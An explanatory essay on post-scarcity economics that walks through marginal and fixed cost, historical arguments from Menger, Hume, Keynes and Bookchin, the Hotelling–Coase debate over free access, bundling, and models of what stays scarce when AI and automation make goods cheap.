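# Post-scarcity economics and the allocation of goods that cost almost nothing to make

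## Scarcity, marginal cost and the claim that markets could recede

Post-scarcity economics is the study of how people would make and share out goods if most cost almost nothing to produce. People who expect this to happen usually cite automation, artificial intelligence, additive manufacturing (3D printing) and cheap energy. They argue that people could then take many goods without paying, or hold them in common, and that prices would remain mainly as charges for pollution, crowding and other harm. The idea is older than any of these technologies. It combines a forecast about costs with a proposal about who should pay for what, and much of the disagreement over it comes from the word "cost", which economists split into several parts.

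### Fixed, marginal and average cost

Take a book that costs $50,000 to write, counting the author's time and the editing, and one cent to send to a reader as a file. The $50,000 is the fixed cost: someone has to meet it before the first copy exists, and it stays the same whether ten people read the book or ten million do. The cent is the marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more copy. The average cost is the total cost divided by the number of copies, so for *n* copies

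average cost = $50,000 / *n* + $0.01

With 1,000 readers, the average cost is $50.01 a copy. With 100,000 readers it is 51 cents, and with ten million it is a cent and a half. The average approaches the marginal cost as readership grows but never reaches it. A book with 1,000 readers can therefore be said to cost about fifty dollars, its average cost, or one cent, its marginal cost. Talk about things becoming free often switches between these two meanings.

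A loaf of bread is different because every loaf needs its own flour, heat and delivery, which make up much of the average cost. AI models are more like the book. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, describes them as a kind of capital that is expensive to develop and cheap to replicate, so a firm can offer a trained model to millions of users at little extra cost. That cost is not zero, since every answer uses electricity and time on a chip. A robot's software can be copied like the book, but its body and the materials it works on cannot.

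Economists also sort goods by whether one person's use takes the good away from others. A loaf of bread is rival because eating it leaves none for anyone else, while a text is non-rival because everyone can read it at once. Rivalry is separate from cost. A paper clip is rival and costs next to nothing, while a film is non-rival and may cost a hundred million dollars to make. Once someone has written a text, there is enough of it for everybody. Bread would become abundant in the same sense only if machines replaced each loaf so cheaply that nobody minded who took one, so the success of free texts is weak evidence that bread could be free too.

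### What a price does

Prices determine who gets a good, because people who value it at less than its price leave it for others. They also show producers what to make and provide sellers with income. Suppose frost kills a third of the world's coffee crop. The price rises and, without anyone giving orders, some drinkers switch to tea, farmers in other regions plant coffee, and growers whose trees survived earn more per sack.

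In *Free to Choose*, a popular defence of free markets, the economists Milton and Rose Friedman (1980) give a slightly different list: prices transmit information, give people an incentive to use the cheapest methods and put resources to their most valued uses, and determine the distribution of income. They argue that nobody can keep some of these functions and drop the rest, because people whose earnings do not depend on the price they receive have little reason to find out what it is or act on it.

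Once a book exists as a file, nobody needs a price to decide who gets a copy, because everyone who asks can have one. But the price has two other functions. Sales show that readers want this sort of book, and they fund the author's next year of writing. Setting the price to zero removes all three functions when only the first has become unnecessary. A defender of free access has to say what will replace the signal and the income, or argue that machines have made both pointless.

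### Free goods, and goods that merely have no price

In *Principles of Economics* (1871), the Austrian economist Carl Menger explains when people need to economise by comparing how much of a good they require with how much is available. When they require more than is available, they hold on to every unit, keep it from spoiling, choose which needs to satisfy, and try to get the most out of what they have. Menger calls this behaviour economising, and the goods that prompt it economic goods. When more is available than people require, they have no reason to do any of this.

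Menger's example is a village on a mountain stream. The stream normally carries 200,000 pails of water a day, and 100,000 in the worst drought. The villagers need at most 300 pails a day, so even in the drought the stream carries more than three hundred times what they can use. A villager who wastes water deprives nobody, and nobody bothers to claim a share. Menger wrote that with goods of this kind "men are communists whenever possible". Economists now call them free goods, meaning goods so plentiful that society gives up nothing when someone uses them.

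On this account, property and economising both arise from scarcity. People want secure possession of a thing because there isn't enough of it for everyone. Menger concluded that no reform could abolish property unless it raised the supply of every economic good enough to meet all requirements, or reduced those requirements. He meant this as an argument against the reformers of his day. Post-scarcity writers in effect accept his condition and say that technology will meet it.

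Menger himself thought history moved in the opposite direction, from abundance towards scarcity. Whether a good is free or economic depends on how its supply compares with people's requirements, not on the good itself. As populations and wants grow and people discover new uses for things, goods that were once free have to be economised. His example was firewood in Germany, which was once free because the country was so thickly wooded, but by his time had to be economised almost everywhere. A forecast of abundance has to assume that supply will outgrow these rising requirements. It also has to account for quality, because people may economise on spring water in a town where river water is free.

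Price can be a misleading guide to scarcity. Menger discusses cities that bring drinking water by aqueduct to public fountains, in larger quantities than the inhabitants can use, and states that provide schooling to everyone. These goods are free to consumers and lose their economic character for them, but someone still has to pay for the aqueducts and schools, and the labour they require could have gone to other things. Menger also reports that peasants in the Carpathians had to buy timber from large landholders who let many thousands of logs rot every year. The wood was plentiful, and it had a price only because the landholders could keep people out of the forest.

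### From Hume to the "age of abundance"

More than a century before Menger, the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what abundance would do to the rules of property. In *Of Justice*, a section of his 1751 *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, he imagines that nature supplies everyone with whatever they could want, without any work. Dividing up goods would then have no purpose, and taking a thing would not injure its holder, who could easily get another just as good. Rules of property, the main part of what Hume means by justice, would be "an idle ceremonial". As evidence from ordinary life, he notes that people leave air and water in common, and land too where it is fertile and the inhabitants are few. In countries where water is hard to find and land is plentiful, they may own the water and leave the land open. Property rules appear where goods are scarce, as one would expect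 if people have them only because they are useful.

Hume's argument concerns rival goods with instant replacements, so it is closer to the robot economy than to the free text. It also depends on the absence of labour. Later in the same section, Hume argues that whatever a person produces by skill or industry should remain that person's property, to encourage the habit. Applied to the $50,000 book, his reasoning would make the copies free but still protect the work of writing it. His remark that nobody can commit an injustice by the most lavish use of air looks wrong now, since dirty air is the textbook case for the charges that post-scarcity writers want to keep. Hume did not think he was describing any real society. He wrote that the common situation lies between plenty and want, because nature gives people little without work but a great deal with it.

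In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in progressive countries would be four to eight times higher within a hundred years. He thought the "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, might be solved or nearly so by then, provided there were no important wars and no important growth in population. He expected people to turn their energies to other things once their absolute needs were met, and thought three hours of work a day might be enough. But he thought the wish to be superior to others might be insatiable.

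In *Post-Scarcity Anarchism*, the American anarchist Murray Bookchin (1971) named the idea and set out its politics. Bookchin held that automatic machinery had brought humanity to the "threshold of a post-scarcity society", in which people would abolish private property, distribute goods according to need and stop buying and selling. For Bookchin, the term covered both abundant goods and the freedom and security that abundance makes possible. An introduction to Bookchin's writings on the website RevoltLib traces this socialist hope at least to Robert Owen, who announced an "age of plenty" in 1818.

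Today the claim comes largely from people who build AI and robots. In an interview with the state-owned China Media Group, released in late September 2026, Elon Musk described an "age of abundance" in which humanoid robots produce more goods and services than people could consume. He said it was not clear that money would matter at all, and that robots would build a castle for anyone who wanted one. Fore (2026), in *Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter' in the future*, notes that Musk has made similar predictions for years and has kept pushing back the date. He also has a financial interest in the prediction, since his pay package at Tesla includes a goal of delivering a million humanoid robots.

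A few days later, at the White House, Musk called abundance by far the most likely outcome and promised a "universal high income", according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*. This promise is hard to reconcile with his prediction that money will stop mattering, because a high income is useful only where things have prices. Kanchwala also cites a far lower forecast from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimates that AI will lift the economy by only about 1 percent by 2035. That estimate bears more on Musk's prediction of general abundance than on the price of any single good, since some things can become very cheap while the economy as a whole grows slowly.

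### The claim in four steps

Put together from these versions, the economic argument runs as follows.

1. Technology lowers the marginal cost of most goods towards zero.
2. Prices follow, because competitors undercut any seller who charges much more than the cost of one more unit.
3. Charging stops being worthwhile. Meters, tickets and billing departments come to cost more than they bring in, so access becomes free and people take what they want.
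4. Prices remain only where use harms others, as with pollution or congestion.

The American writer Jeremy Rifkin popularized the argument as the "zero marginal cost society". The idea of letting people take what they want for free is much older, and the Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin had already limited it to plentiful goods and proposed rationing the rest.

Any of these steps can fail even if the one before it holds. The Carpathian landholders had timber to spare but still charged for it because nobody could undercut them. Charging one cent for a file loses money if the payment costs five cents to process, but a seller can easily bundle a thousand files into a monthly subscription and charge for that. Small costs also add up when people take without limit. If a billion people each download a hundred files at a cost of one cent per file, someone has to pay a billion dollars. The largest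 gap is the $50,000 cost of writing the book, which is neither a marginal cost nor a harm to third parties. If prices remained only for harm, no price would cover it.

Most people who make the claim do not hold that all scarcity will end. In *Three Observations* (2025), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects the price of many goods to fall dramatically, but adds that the prices of luxury goods and a few inherently limited resources such as land may rise even more dramatically. Keynes's exception for superiority points to what economists now call positional goods, which people value for being better or rarer than what others have. The continued scarcity of beachfront land therefore does not refute the claim, which depends on how much of people's spending would go to such things once the rest was cheap.

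Different parts of the argument need different kinds of evidence. Yearly records of what it takes to supply a good show whether its marginal cost is falling. Prices alone don't show this, because an owner can hold a price above cost and a government can hold it below, but comparing prices with costs shows whether prices follow costs. Whether free access works once a good is cheap depends on how people behave, which researchers can study in experiments that set a price to zero and in places where people already use electricity, buses or software without paying. Existing charges on pollution and congestion show what charging for harm can achieve. Theory has to address who would pay the fixed costs if copies were free and what would stay scarce if machines did most of the work, because no records yet cover these questions.

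## What theory says about charging for a good that costs nothing to copy

In the 1930s and 1940s, economists disagreed about who should pay the fixed cost of a good, usually taking a bridge as their example. As long as a bridge is uncrowded, one more person can cross at almost no cost to anyone, much as one more reader can download a book, so their arguments apply to digital goods with few changes.

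### Hotelling's free bridge

The economist Harold Hotelling argued in *The General Welfare in Relation to Problems of Taxation* (1938) that people are best off overall when everything sells at its marginal cost, so a good with no marginal cost should be free. Suppose crossing a bridge is worth $3 to a driver and costs nothing to supply. If the toll is $5, the driver stays at home and loses $3 of benefit, while the owner collects nothing and nobody saves any resources.

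The right price for crossing an uncrowded bridge is therefore zero, so tolls cannot pay for building it. Hotelling wanted governments to meet the fixed costs of bridges, railways, waterworks and power plants from taxes on incomes, inheritances and the site value of land. He rejected the common view that "every tub must stand on its own bottom", meaning that each industry should cover all its costs from its own sales.

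Take a service that costs $1,000,000 to build and nothing to use. Some 100,000 people might use it, and the values they put on it range evenly from $0 to $40. At a price of *p* dollars, the number who still want it is

users = 100,000 − 2,500*p*

and the seller's receipts are *p* times that number. Receipts peak at a price of $20, when 50,000 people pay and the seller collects exactly $1,000,000. No other single price covers the cost. But the remaining 50,000 people, who value the service at $10 on average, go without. That wastes $500,000 of value, since serving them would have cost nothing. With free access, everyone uses the service and they get $2,000,000 of value from it. After subtracting the cost of building, society gains $1,000,000 with free access and $500,000 with the price.

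Hotelling credited the idea of marginal cost pricing to Jules Dupuit, a French engineer who wrote about tolls in the 1840s. Ekelund (1968), in *Jules Dupuit and the Early Theory of Marginal Cost Pricing*, argues that Hotelling was mistaken. Dupuit wanted a publicly owned bridge to charge a toll that would cover interest and upkeep. He disliked subsidies paid from taxes, partly because he expected politicians to pick the wrong projects. In his table for an imaginary bridge, free passage leads to 100 crossings with a total value of 445 units. The toll he wanted, 1 unit, cuts the crossings to 80 and wastes 20 units of value. A toll of 5, which a profit-seeking company would choose, cuts them to 33 and wastes 169.

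Dupuit also noticed that the loss grows roughly with the square of the toll, which weakens the case for charging nothing. In the example above, the waste at a price of *p* dollars is 1,250*p*² dollars. A price of $20 wastes $500,000, while a price of $10 wastes $125,000 and still brings in $750,000. A price of $1 wastes $1,250, so a token charge does almost no harm if people treat $1 as only slightly worse than free.

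### Coase's objections

The British economist Ronald Coase replied to Hotelling in 1946 with *The Marginal Cost Controversy*, which he later reprinted in *The Firm, the Market, and the Law* (1988). His main objection was that the number of people who use a free service doesn't show whether it was worth building, only that each of them values it at more than zero. Suppose the values people place on the service in the example range from $0 to $16 instead of $0 to $40. All 100,000 users together would then get $800,000 from a service that costs $1,000,000, so nobody should build it. Yet if a government built it and opened it for free, 100,000 people would use it, as many as before.

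Charging a price would have given some warning, since even the best single price, $8, would have brought in only $400,000. Hotelling had dismissed this kind of test, writing that whether it had been wise to create an existing industry was "an interesting historical question". Coase answered that a government will find it harder to choose its next railways if it never learns whether its past ones were worth their cost.

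Officials could instead estimate what each person would have paid, and Hotelling's plan relied on such estimates. Coase doubted that they would be accurate. He also found the procedure paradoxical, as he explained in a 1970 article that the Fraser Institute's *Problems of Monopoly* quotes. The government works out whether a consumer would pay the full cost and, "if he is willing to pay, it does not charge him". Coase thought that if officials could make these estimates cheaply and well, it would make sense to abolish prices altogether.

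The market test can also lead to the wrong decision. If the highest value anyone places on the service is *v*, the service is worth 50,000*v* to everyone together, but a single price can raise at most 25,000*v*. The service is worth building once *v* passes $20, but a single price can cover its cost only once *v* reaches $40. If *v* is $30, the service would create $1,500,000 of value for a cost of $1,000,000, but no seller limited to one price would build it. Coase conceded this point and concluded that the choice between free access and a price equal to average cost did not present "any clear-cut case".

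Free supply can also create the demand that seems to justify it. In Coase's example, a carrier brings goods from a central market to customers who each live on a separate road, and each trip costs the same however much the carrier loads. If taxpayers pay for the trips, customers have no reason to consider that cost when deciding where to live. Duffy's *The Marginal Cost Controversy in Intellectual Property* (2004) applies this to a commuter railway. Once people have moved to a distant suburb because the government pays the railway's fixed costs, they need the train. An official who measured their demand might conclude that the subsidy was right, although fewer people would have moved there if they had expected to pay the full cost.

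Coase also pointed out that under Hotelling's plan, people who never use the bridge pay for those who do. Hotelling expected a government to build so many projects in so many places that most people would gain more than they paid, but Coase saw no reason to assume this. He guessed that small towns would gain most from cheap utilities, because remote areas would not get the service and the gap between marginal and average cost was smaller in cities.

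Taxes also do damage, since an income tax discourages work much as a toll discourages crossing. Hotelling later accepted this, though he thought the damage was probably smaller. In the example, suppose that raising a dollar in tax destroys 25 cents of value elsewhere in the economy. Free access then wastes $250,000, compared with $500,000 at the $20 price. But a price of about $6.70, with taxes covering the rest, wastes only about $167,000. If taxes do any damage, the best price is above zero, unless collecting it costs too much. A tax on land sites might avoid this problem because owners cannot respond by supplying less land, but Coase questioned whether such taxes would raise enough.

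### Charging separately for access and use

Coase's alternative was multi-part pricing. In its simplest form, the two-part tariff, customers pay a fixed charge for access and a charge per unit equal to marginal cost. The carrier's customers would each pay for the trip, then buy as much as they liked at the central market price. They would face the right price for each additional unit, and by paying the fixed charge they would show that the service was worth its cost. Many electricity bills have this form, with one charge for energy and another for the wires. An Australian offer of free electricity around midday lowers only the energy charge in those hours.

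The carrier is an easy case because each trip serves one customer, who clearly caused its cost. A bridge serves everyone at once, and Wiseman (1957), in *The theory of public utility price*, pointed out that the two-part tariff offers no single correct way to divide such a common cost. The fixed charge can also keep people out. If people value a year's use of the bridge at between $0 and $40, an annual pass has to cost $20 to cover the $1,000,000, and half of the people still go without. The pass works perfectly only when people value the bridge alike. If everyone valued a year's use at $20, a $10 pass would pay for the bridge and exclude nobody.

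When people value a service differently, the owner can collect more by charging them different amounts. If each person paid half of what the service was worth to them, the average payment would be $10, and the owner would collect the full $1,000,000 from 100,000 users. *Frisch, Hotelling, and the Marginal-Cost Pricing Controversy* (Strøm, 2013) opens with a French description of a similar ideal toll, under which travellers pay in proportion to their benefit and as many cross as if it were free. Student discounts are a crude attempt to charge this way. It is hard to find out how much each person benefits, because people who expect to pay more if they value something highly have a reason to hide it.

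Wiseman's more basic objection, which also applies to talk of zero marginal cost today, was that marginal cost depends on how far ahead one plans. One more crossing this afternoon costs nothing, but a decision to keep the bridge open for fifty years includes the cost of resurfacing and eventually replacing it. Wiseman noted that considering only current costs would mean giving products away. Similarly, an answer from an AI model costs little more than electricity while chips are idle, but a company that expects many more questions over the next few years has to buy more chips.

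Frischmann and Hogendorn (2015) write in *Retrospectives* that Coase and his allies won the debate over marginal cost pricing, but that its merits can depend on the industry. Regulators now generally let utilities charge enough to recover their fixed costs.

### Rifkin's forecast

Hotelling recommended a policy to governments, while Jeremy Rifkin used a similar idea to predict what competition will do without government action. In *How the marginal cost revolution is aiding the emergence of post-capitalist commons* (2014), he argues that firms keep adopting better technology to undercut their rivals, until marginal costs are near zero and profits disappear. He expects the "Internet of Things", a network of sensors and software attached to machines and buildings, to extend this process from music and news to energy and manufactured goods.

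People would then produce and share much of what they need through what Rifkin calls the Collaborative Commons, which includes cooperatives, nonprofit organisations and online communities. He predicts that by 2050 it will probably be the main way of organising economic life in most of the world. Capitalist firms would survive in niches, and markets would still allocate goods with substantial marginal costs.

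Rifkin acknowledges fixed costs. In a newspaper article, *The Rise of Anti-Capitalism* (2014), he calls those of solar and wind power "somewhat pricey". He also grants in his book that firms could not earn back their investment if consumers paid only marginal cost, and that market leaders would therefore seek a monopoly. A blogger quotes this passage in *Jeremy Rifkin, The Zero Marginal Cost Society* (2014) and calls the reasoning a "gross fallacy". Some economists object that nobody would invest if consumers paid only marginal cost. Rifkin replies that millions of people already create software, videos and green energy together without relying on exclusive rights.

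That reply depends on people being willing to take on costs they may not recover, and low marginal cost does not show that they are. It is more convincing for a video than for a chip factory. Rifkin's evidence on the nonprofit sector is also weaker than it looks. He reports that in 34 countries about half of the sector's revenue comes from fees and 36 percent from governments. Most of the money therefore comes from prices and taxes, the two sources economists had been arguing about since Hotelling.

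Competition that would bring prices down to marginal cost can deter firms from entering the market. Suppose two firms each spend $1,000,000 to build the same service, and both charge $20. Either can win all the customers by charging $19. The other then does better by charging $18 than by making no sales, and the undercutting continues until the price reaches zero, because any price above zero is better than losing the customer. Each firm has then lost its $1,000,000. An investor who foresees this will not build the second service, so the first firm can keep charging $20. If outsiders can copy the service for free, even the first firm has no reason to build it. This kind of competition therefore tends to lead to either a single seller who charges well above marginal cost or no product.

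Hovenkamp's *United States Competition Policy in Crisis* recounts that American economists worried about this for roughly fifty years, calling it "ruinous" competition. The debate ended in the early 1930s, when Joan Robinson and Edward Chamberlin modelled firms that sell similar but not identical products. A novelist can charge more than the cost of a copy because a cheaper novel by someone else is a different book. The Cato Institute's *Clumsy Case Against Markets*, a critical review of Rifkin, points out that businesses have long sold goods with almost no marginal cost at a profit. A reviewer in HuffPost was more sympathetic to the commons but worried that owners of the infrastructure beneath it can charge far above marginal cost and defend this as recovering their fixed costs.

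### How sellers cover the fixed cost

A seller can charge for a good only if they can keep out people who don't pay. In *Speculative Microeconomics for Tomorrow's Economy*, DeLong and Froomkin (1999) call this power excludability and list it as one of three conditions behind the usual case for markets. The others are rivalry and transparency, which means that buyers know what they are getting. Digital goods strain all three. People can copy files without permission, an additional user costs almost nothing, and buyers often cannot judge a program until they have spent weeks learning it. If they misjudge it, the price they are willing to pay is a poor measure of its value.

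Sellers have found ways around much of this. A subscription with unlimited use is a two-part tariff (a fixed fee plus a charge per use) with the charge per use set to zero, so the price doesn't discourage subscribers from playing one more song. The fixed fee still keeps out people who would use the service only a little, but sellers can reduce that problem by putting many different things into one subscription.

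*Bundling Information Goods* (Bakos and Brynjolfsson, 1999) explains why this works. A seller can predict what a person would pay for a large collection much more easily than what they would pay for one article or film, because high and low values tend to cancel out. Suppose a firm owns 100 services like the one in the example, and how much a person values one is unrelated to how much they value the others. Each person values each service at somewhere between $0 and $40, but most people value the whole set at close to $2,000. If the firm charges $1,800 for everything, about 96 percent of people buy. The table gives the results per service.

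| How people pay | Share with access | Value users keep | Seller's receipts | Value wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single price of $20 | 50% | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Bundle of 100 for $1,800 | about 96% | about $200,000 | about $1,725,000 | about $75,000 |
| Free, with taxes paying the $1,000,000 | 100% | $2,000,000 before tax | $0 | $0 before any damage from taxes |

The bundle gives almost everyone access without any subsidy, but the seller keeps most of the gain. Bakos and Brynjolfsson prove that, under their assumptions, the waste per good and the users' gain per good both fall towards zero as a bundle grows. The result is weaker when some people consistently value the goods more than others do, for instance because they are richer. The seller then does better by offering several bundles at different prices.

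Bundling also depends on low marginal cost, because the seller supplies things that many buyers hardly want. Bakos and Brynjolfsson calculate that if buyers' values are spread evenly from zero to some maximum, very large bundles are no longer worthwhile once marginal cost exceeds about 41 percent of that maximum, or $16.40 in the example. If 99 percent of people have no use for any given item, the limit falls to 0.41 percent.

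A seller can give a good away and charge advertisers instead. DeLong and Froomkin use broadcast television to show how this affects which programmes get made. Suppose one programme would fascinate 500,000 people, who would pay $10 each, and another would seem slightly better than nothing to 30 million, who would pay ten cents each. The first is worth $5 million to viewers and the second $3 million. But advertisers pay mainly for the number of viewers, so the network picks the second. Viewers watch for free, but what gets made no longer depends on how much they value it. DeLong and Froomkin expected this bias to shrink as channels became cheaper and more numerous.

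Copyright and patents give sellers the right to stop others from copying. That right lets the seller in the example keep the price at $20, which funds the service but also causes the $500,000 of waste. The legal scholar Lessig explains the standard reasoning by contrasting songs with sunshine. Someone has to make songs, and may make fewer if everyone else can take them for free.

Governments could instead pay inventors and let anyone copy the result. Duffy points out that this applies Hotelling's proposal for bridges to inventions, and that Coase's objections also apply. The economists Steven Shavell and Tanguy van Ypersele proposed tax-funded rewards that would make software free and drugs much cheaper. For this to work, the government has to know what each invention is worth. A company deciding whether to replace clerks with free software would also ignore the cost of writing it, and might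 automate too much.

Michael Kremer suggested using auctions to find a patent's value. Firms would bid for the patent, and the government would usually pay the inventor a price based on the bids and make the invention free to use. A few patents, chosen at random, would go to the winning bidders, so that firms had a reason to bid carefully. Duffy doubts that a government would keep to this rule if the random draw gave a private firm the patent on a cure for AIDS.

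Michael Abramowicz proposed giving an agency wide discretion to award prizes long after the work was done. Duffy compares this with a programme that the US Federal Communications Commission began in 1991 to reward innovators with licences to use radio frequencies. Firms lobbied so heavily for the rewards that the programme became controversial, and Congress ended it in 1997.

### When zero marginal cost is enough

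When a good has a low marginal cost, it is wasteful to turn away someone who wants a copy. But the low marginal cost does not show that the original was worth making, or that sellers will stop charging. Whether free access is the best arrangement also depends on the fixed cost.

The cost of creating a work may already have been met. Nobody has to pay again for the writing of a novel whose author died a century ago, so charging for the text would only reduce the number of readers. If the work has yet to be created and copies will be free, taxpayers, donors or volunteers have to be willing to meet the cost, and they need some way of knowing what is worth making.

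The fixed cost may also fall. Suppose AI could build the $1,000,000 service for $10,000. A price of about ten cents would then cover it. Only about 250 of the 100,000 people would go without, and they would lose benefits worth about $12.50 in total. Collecting ten cents from everyone else might well cost more than it was worth, and a small charity could pay the full $10,000 instead. Marginal cost is zero in both cases, so only the fall in fixed cost explains the change. But people may respond to cheaper software by ordering more of it, and a hundred services at $10,000 each cost as much as the original one.

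## What theory says stays scarce when production is automated

The arguments about bridges and books concern one good at a time. If machines make many goods cheap at once, people must choose whether to use the money and materials they save to get more of those goods or to bid for things machines cannot make more of, such as land. Their choice determines whether cheap production makes land more expensive and whether a society could afford to give the cheap goods away.

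### Land rent when other goods get cheap

*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy with three goods. People can use a general resource directly, or firms can turn it into an automated good, such as meals from a robot kitchen. Better machines make more meals from each unit of the resource. The third good is land, whose quantity never changes. Its owners receive a scarcity rent, which is income from owning something nobody can make more of.

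Song used AI tools heavily for the algebra and the drafting, but readers can check the main result themselves in three steps.

1. In the model, a person with *s* units of land and *z* units of the general resource gets satisfaction β log *s* from the land and γ log *z* from the resource, where β and γ are weights for how much people care about each. One more unit of land therefore adds β/*s*, and one more unit of the resource adds γ/*z*. Land costs *p* and the resource costs 1. People spend until the last bit of money brings the same satisfaction either way, so β/(*ps*) = γ/*z*, which means that *ps* = (β/γ)*z*.
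2. Adding this up over everyone, total land rent equals β/γ times all the resource that people use directly.
3. The resource has only two uses, so people use directly whatever is left after firms have made the automated good.

If there are *M* units of the resource, and firms make *X* automated goods that take *q* units each, then

land rent = (β/γ) × (*M* − *qX*)

Competition keeps the price of the automated good at its cost, *q*, so *qX* is also the amount people spend on it. The table shows the results for 100 units of the resource and equal weights (β/γ = 1).

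| Change | Price of a meal | Meals | Spending on meals | Land rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Price falls by seven-eighths, use doubles | 0.125 | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Price halves, use doubles | 0.5 | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Price halves, use triples | 0.5 | 120 | 60 | 40 |

Meals become cheaper in every case, but rent rises only when total spending on meals falls. Rent can reach 90 even though people also use the remaining 90 units themselves, because rent passes the resource from tenant to landlord without using it up.

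When the price of a good falls, people use more of it, which economists call rebound. The size of the rebound depends on how quickly people tire of the good. In a version of the model where everyone is alike, spending on meals stays constant if doubling the number of meals halves the value of an additional one. If the value falls by more than half, people spend less on meals and rent rises, and if it falls by less than half, they spend more on meals and rent falls. A prediction that AI will push up land prices therefore needs evidence about demand as well as technology.

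### Expenditure abundance

Song calls a good abundant only if the share of society's resources used to make it shrinks towards zero as technology improves. This condition, expenditure abundance, is much harder to meet than low marginal cost. If meals become a thousand times cheaper and people order a thousand times as many, each meal costs almost nothing, but kitchens that used 40 of society's 100 units of resources still use 40.

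Even expenditure abundance may not be enough for free access. When a meal costs 0.125, people eat 80 and stop, because another would be worth less to them than its price. If meals were free, they would continue until another was worth nothing. If that happened at 160 meals, free access would take 20 units of the resource, which society could probably supply. But in Song's simulations another unit always has some value, so demand under free access would have no limit, even in cases where paying customers spend almost nothing. Demand for food is limited because people get full, but demand for computing may not be, since a person could always ask for another simulation or a longer search.

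The model assumes that people always divide what they have left between land and other things in the same proportion, that no seller has market power, and that land supply never responds to its price. In a real city, owners may build upwards when rents rise, which would hold rents down. The model also assumes that the automated good is rival, so it fits meals and computing time better than texts, which raise the problem of fixed costs instead.

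### When computing power earns rent

Song shows that a fixed stock of chips can lose its rent, even though chips, like land, are limited in supply in the short run. Suppose firms combine chips with other inputs, spend 35 percent of their costs on chips, and face customers who want a fixed number of answers. As technology improves, firms need fewer other inputs to supply those answers, so their total costs fall towards zero. Chip owners still receive 35 percent of those costs, so their rent falls towards zero too. In Song's simulation, it drops from 64 units to a few millionths of one.

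The result changes if something limits the number of answers. Suppose a data centre's power connection allows a million answers a day, and each costs half a cent to produce. If people would buy exactly a million at one cent, the price will be one cent, because at any lower price they would want more than the data centre can supply. Its owner earns $5,000 a day above cost. If the cost of an answer falls to a tenth of a cent, the price stays at one cent and the owner earns $9,000. The owner keeps the whole saving, so prices need not fall with marginal cost, even without collusion. The rent lasts until someone builds another data centre or demand falls.

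For decades, people found new uses for computing too slowly to keep its price up. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Philip Trammell offers a "pessimistic framing" of Moore's law, the steady improvement of chips, in which the value of computation halves every 18 months. Patel notes that the trend may have turned, since an Nvidia H100 chip costs more to rent than it did three years earlier, even though newer chips are much better. This rise in price looks more like Song's binding limit than the fixed stock.

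### Baumol's cost disease

Labour can also stay scarce, at least in jobs that machines cannot do. If a worker can make ten chairs or give ten haircuts in a day, a haircut costs as much as a chair. New machines then let the same worker make 100 chairs a day. Barbers still give ten haircuts a day, but they could now earn more in the chair factory, so salons have to raise their pay. A haircut ends up costing as much as ten chairs. This effect is called Baumol's cost disease, after the American economist William Baumol, who wrote about it in the 1960s.

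The effect on the whole economy depends on how willing people are to buy more chairs in place of haircuts. Suppose they always want one haircut for every chair. Each worker then produces five of each per day before the new machines arrive and about nine of each afterwards, when haircuts take up 91 percent of all work. Even if chairs needed no labour, output per worker would rise only to ten of each a day, twice the original number. If chairs had taken only 2 percent of the work to begin with, eliminating that work would have raised output by about 2 percent.

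In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, an early version of a 2021 article, Nordhaus (2017) looked for this pattern in 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929. Goods whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending over time, which slowed consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. But information goods and services, including telecommunications and internet access, took a rising share even as they got steadily cheaper. By Song's definition they were becoming less abundant, although Nordhaus found no consistent evidence that the price cuts caused the extra spending.

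Rising incomes may have had more to do with it. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, tried to separate the two causes by fitting a model of demand to household surveys from the United States and India and to postwar records from 39 countries. For the average American household, a 10 percent rise in total spending at unchanged prices raises spending on farm products by about 4 percent, on manufactured goods by 8 percent and on services by 12 percent. As households get richer, they therefore spend a larger share of their budgets on services, even if prices stay the same.

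In Comin and colleagues' model, income rather than prices accounts for over 73 percent of the predicted movement of jobs between sectors within countries. In their comparison of farming with manufacturing, price changes alone account for just 2 percent. But the model fits the share of jobs in services much less well than the share in farming, and in an earlier study of the United States, Timo Boppart gave income and prices roughly equal weight. If income matters as much as Comin and colleagues think, what stays scarce in the long run will depend on what people want once they are much richer, and Song's assumption that people always split their remaining money in the same way is a poor guide.

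### Goods that need a person

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects richer people to spend more on things they value partly because a person made or provided them. Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector, which includes teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and craft work. A job can belong to it even if machines do most of the tasks. For instance, patients might let software read their scans and fill in the insurance forms but still pay to hear the diagnosis from a doctor.

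Imas cites Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per shop. Imas also cites American spending data, in which the richest fifth of households spend 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, with a wider gap for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Neither example separates the appeal of the person from the appeal of the service, because most diners have never been able to choose an equally good restaurant run by robots. Imas acknowledges in the interview with Patel that nobody has measured, job by job, how much people would pay to keep a human involved. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which exclusivity added more to the value of human-made art than to the value of AI-made art.

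Trammell objects that comparisons between rich and poor today take the list of available goods as given. The rich have always spent more on singers than the poor have, and people are now hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages. Yet singers and other performers still receive almost none of total spending, because people invented other things to buy. Trammell imagines a Mongolian in 1400 who foresees automation but no new products, and who might therefore expect everyone to get their fill of yurts, yogurt and horses and spend the rest on singers.

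Imas replies that the relational sector is much broader than the performing arts and that its main branches already employ nearly 50 million Americans. Imas also claims only that spending and jobs will move towards this sector as commodities get cheap, which could happen even while wages fall as a share of all income. Trammell's argument is stronger against the idea that people will keep spending most of their income on human work, since AI is likely to speed up the invention of new products too.

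### Positional goods

Positional goods would stay scarce even if machines could imitate people perfectly, because producing more of them cannot put everyone ahead of everyone else. The economist Fred Hirsch, who named them in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), compared pursuing them to standing on tiptoe in a crowd, which doesn't help anyone see better if everyone does it.

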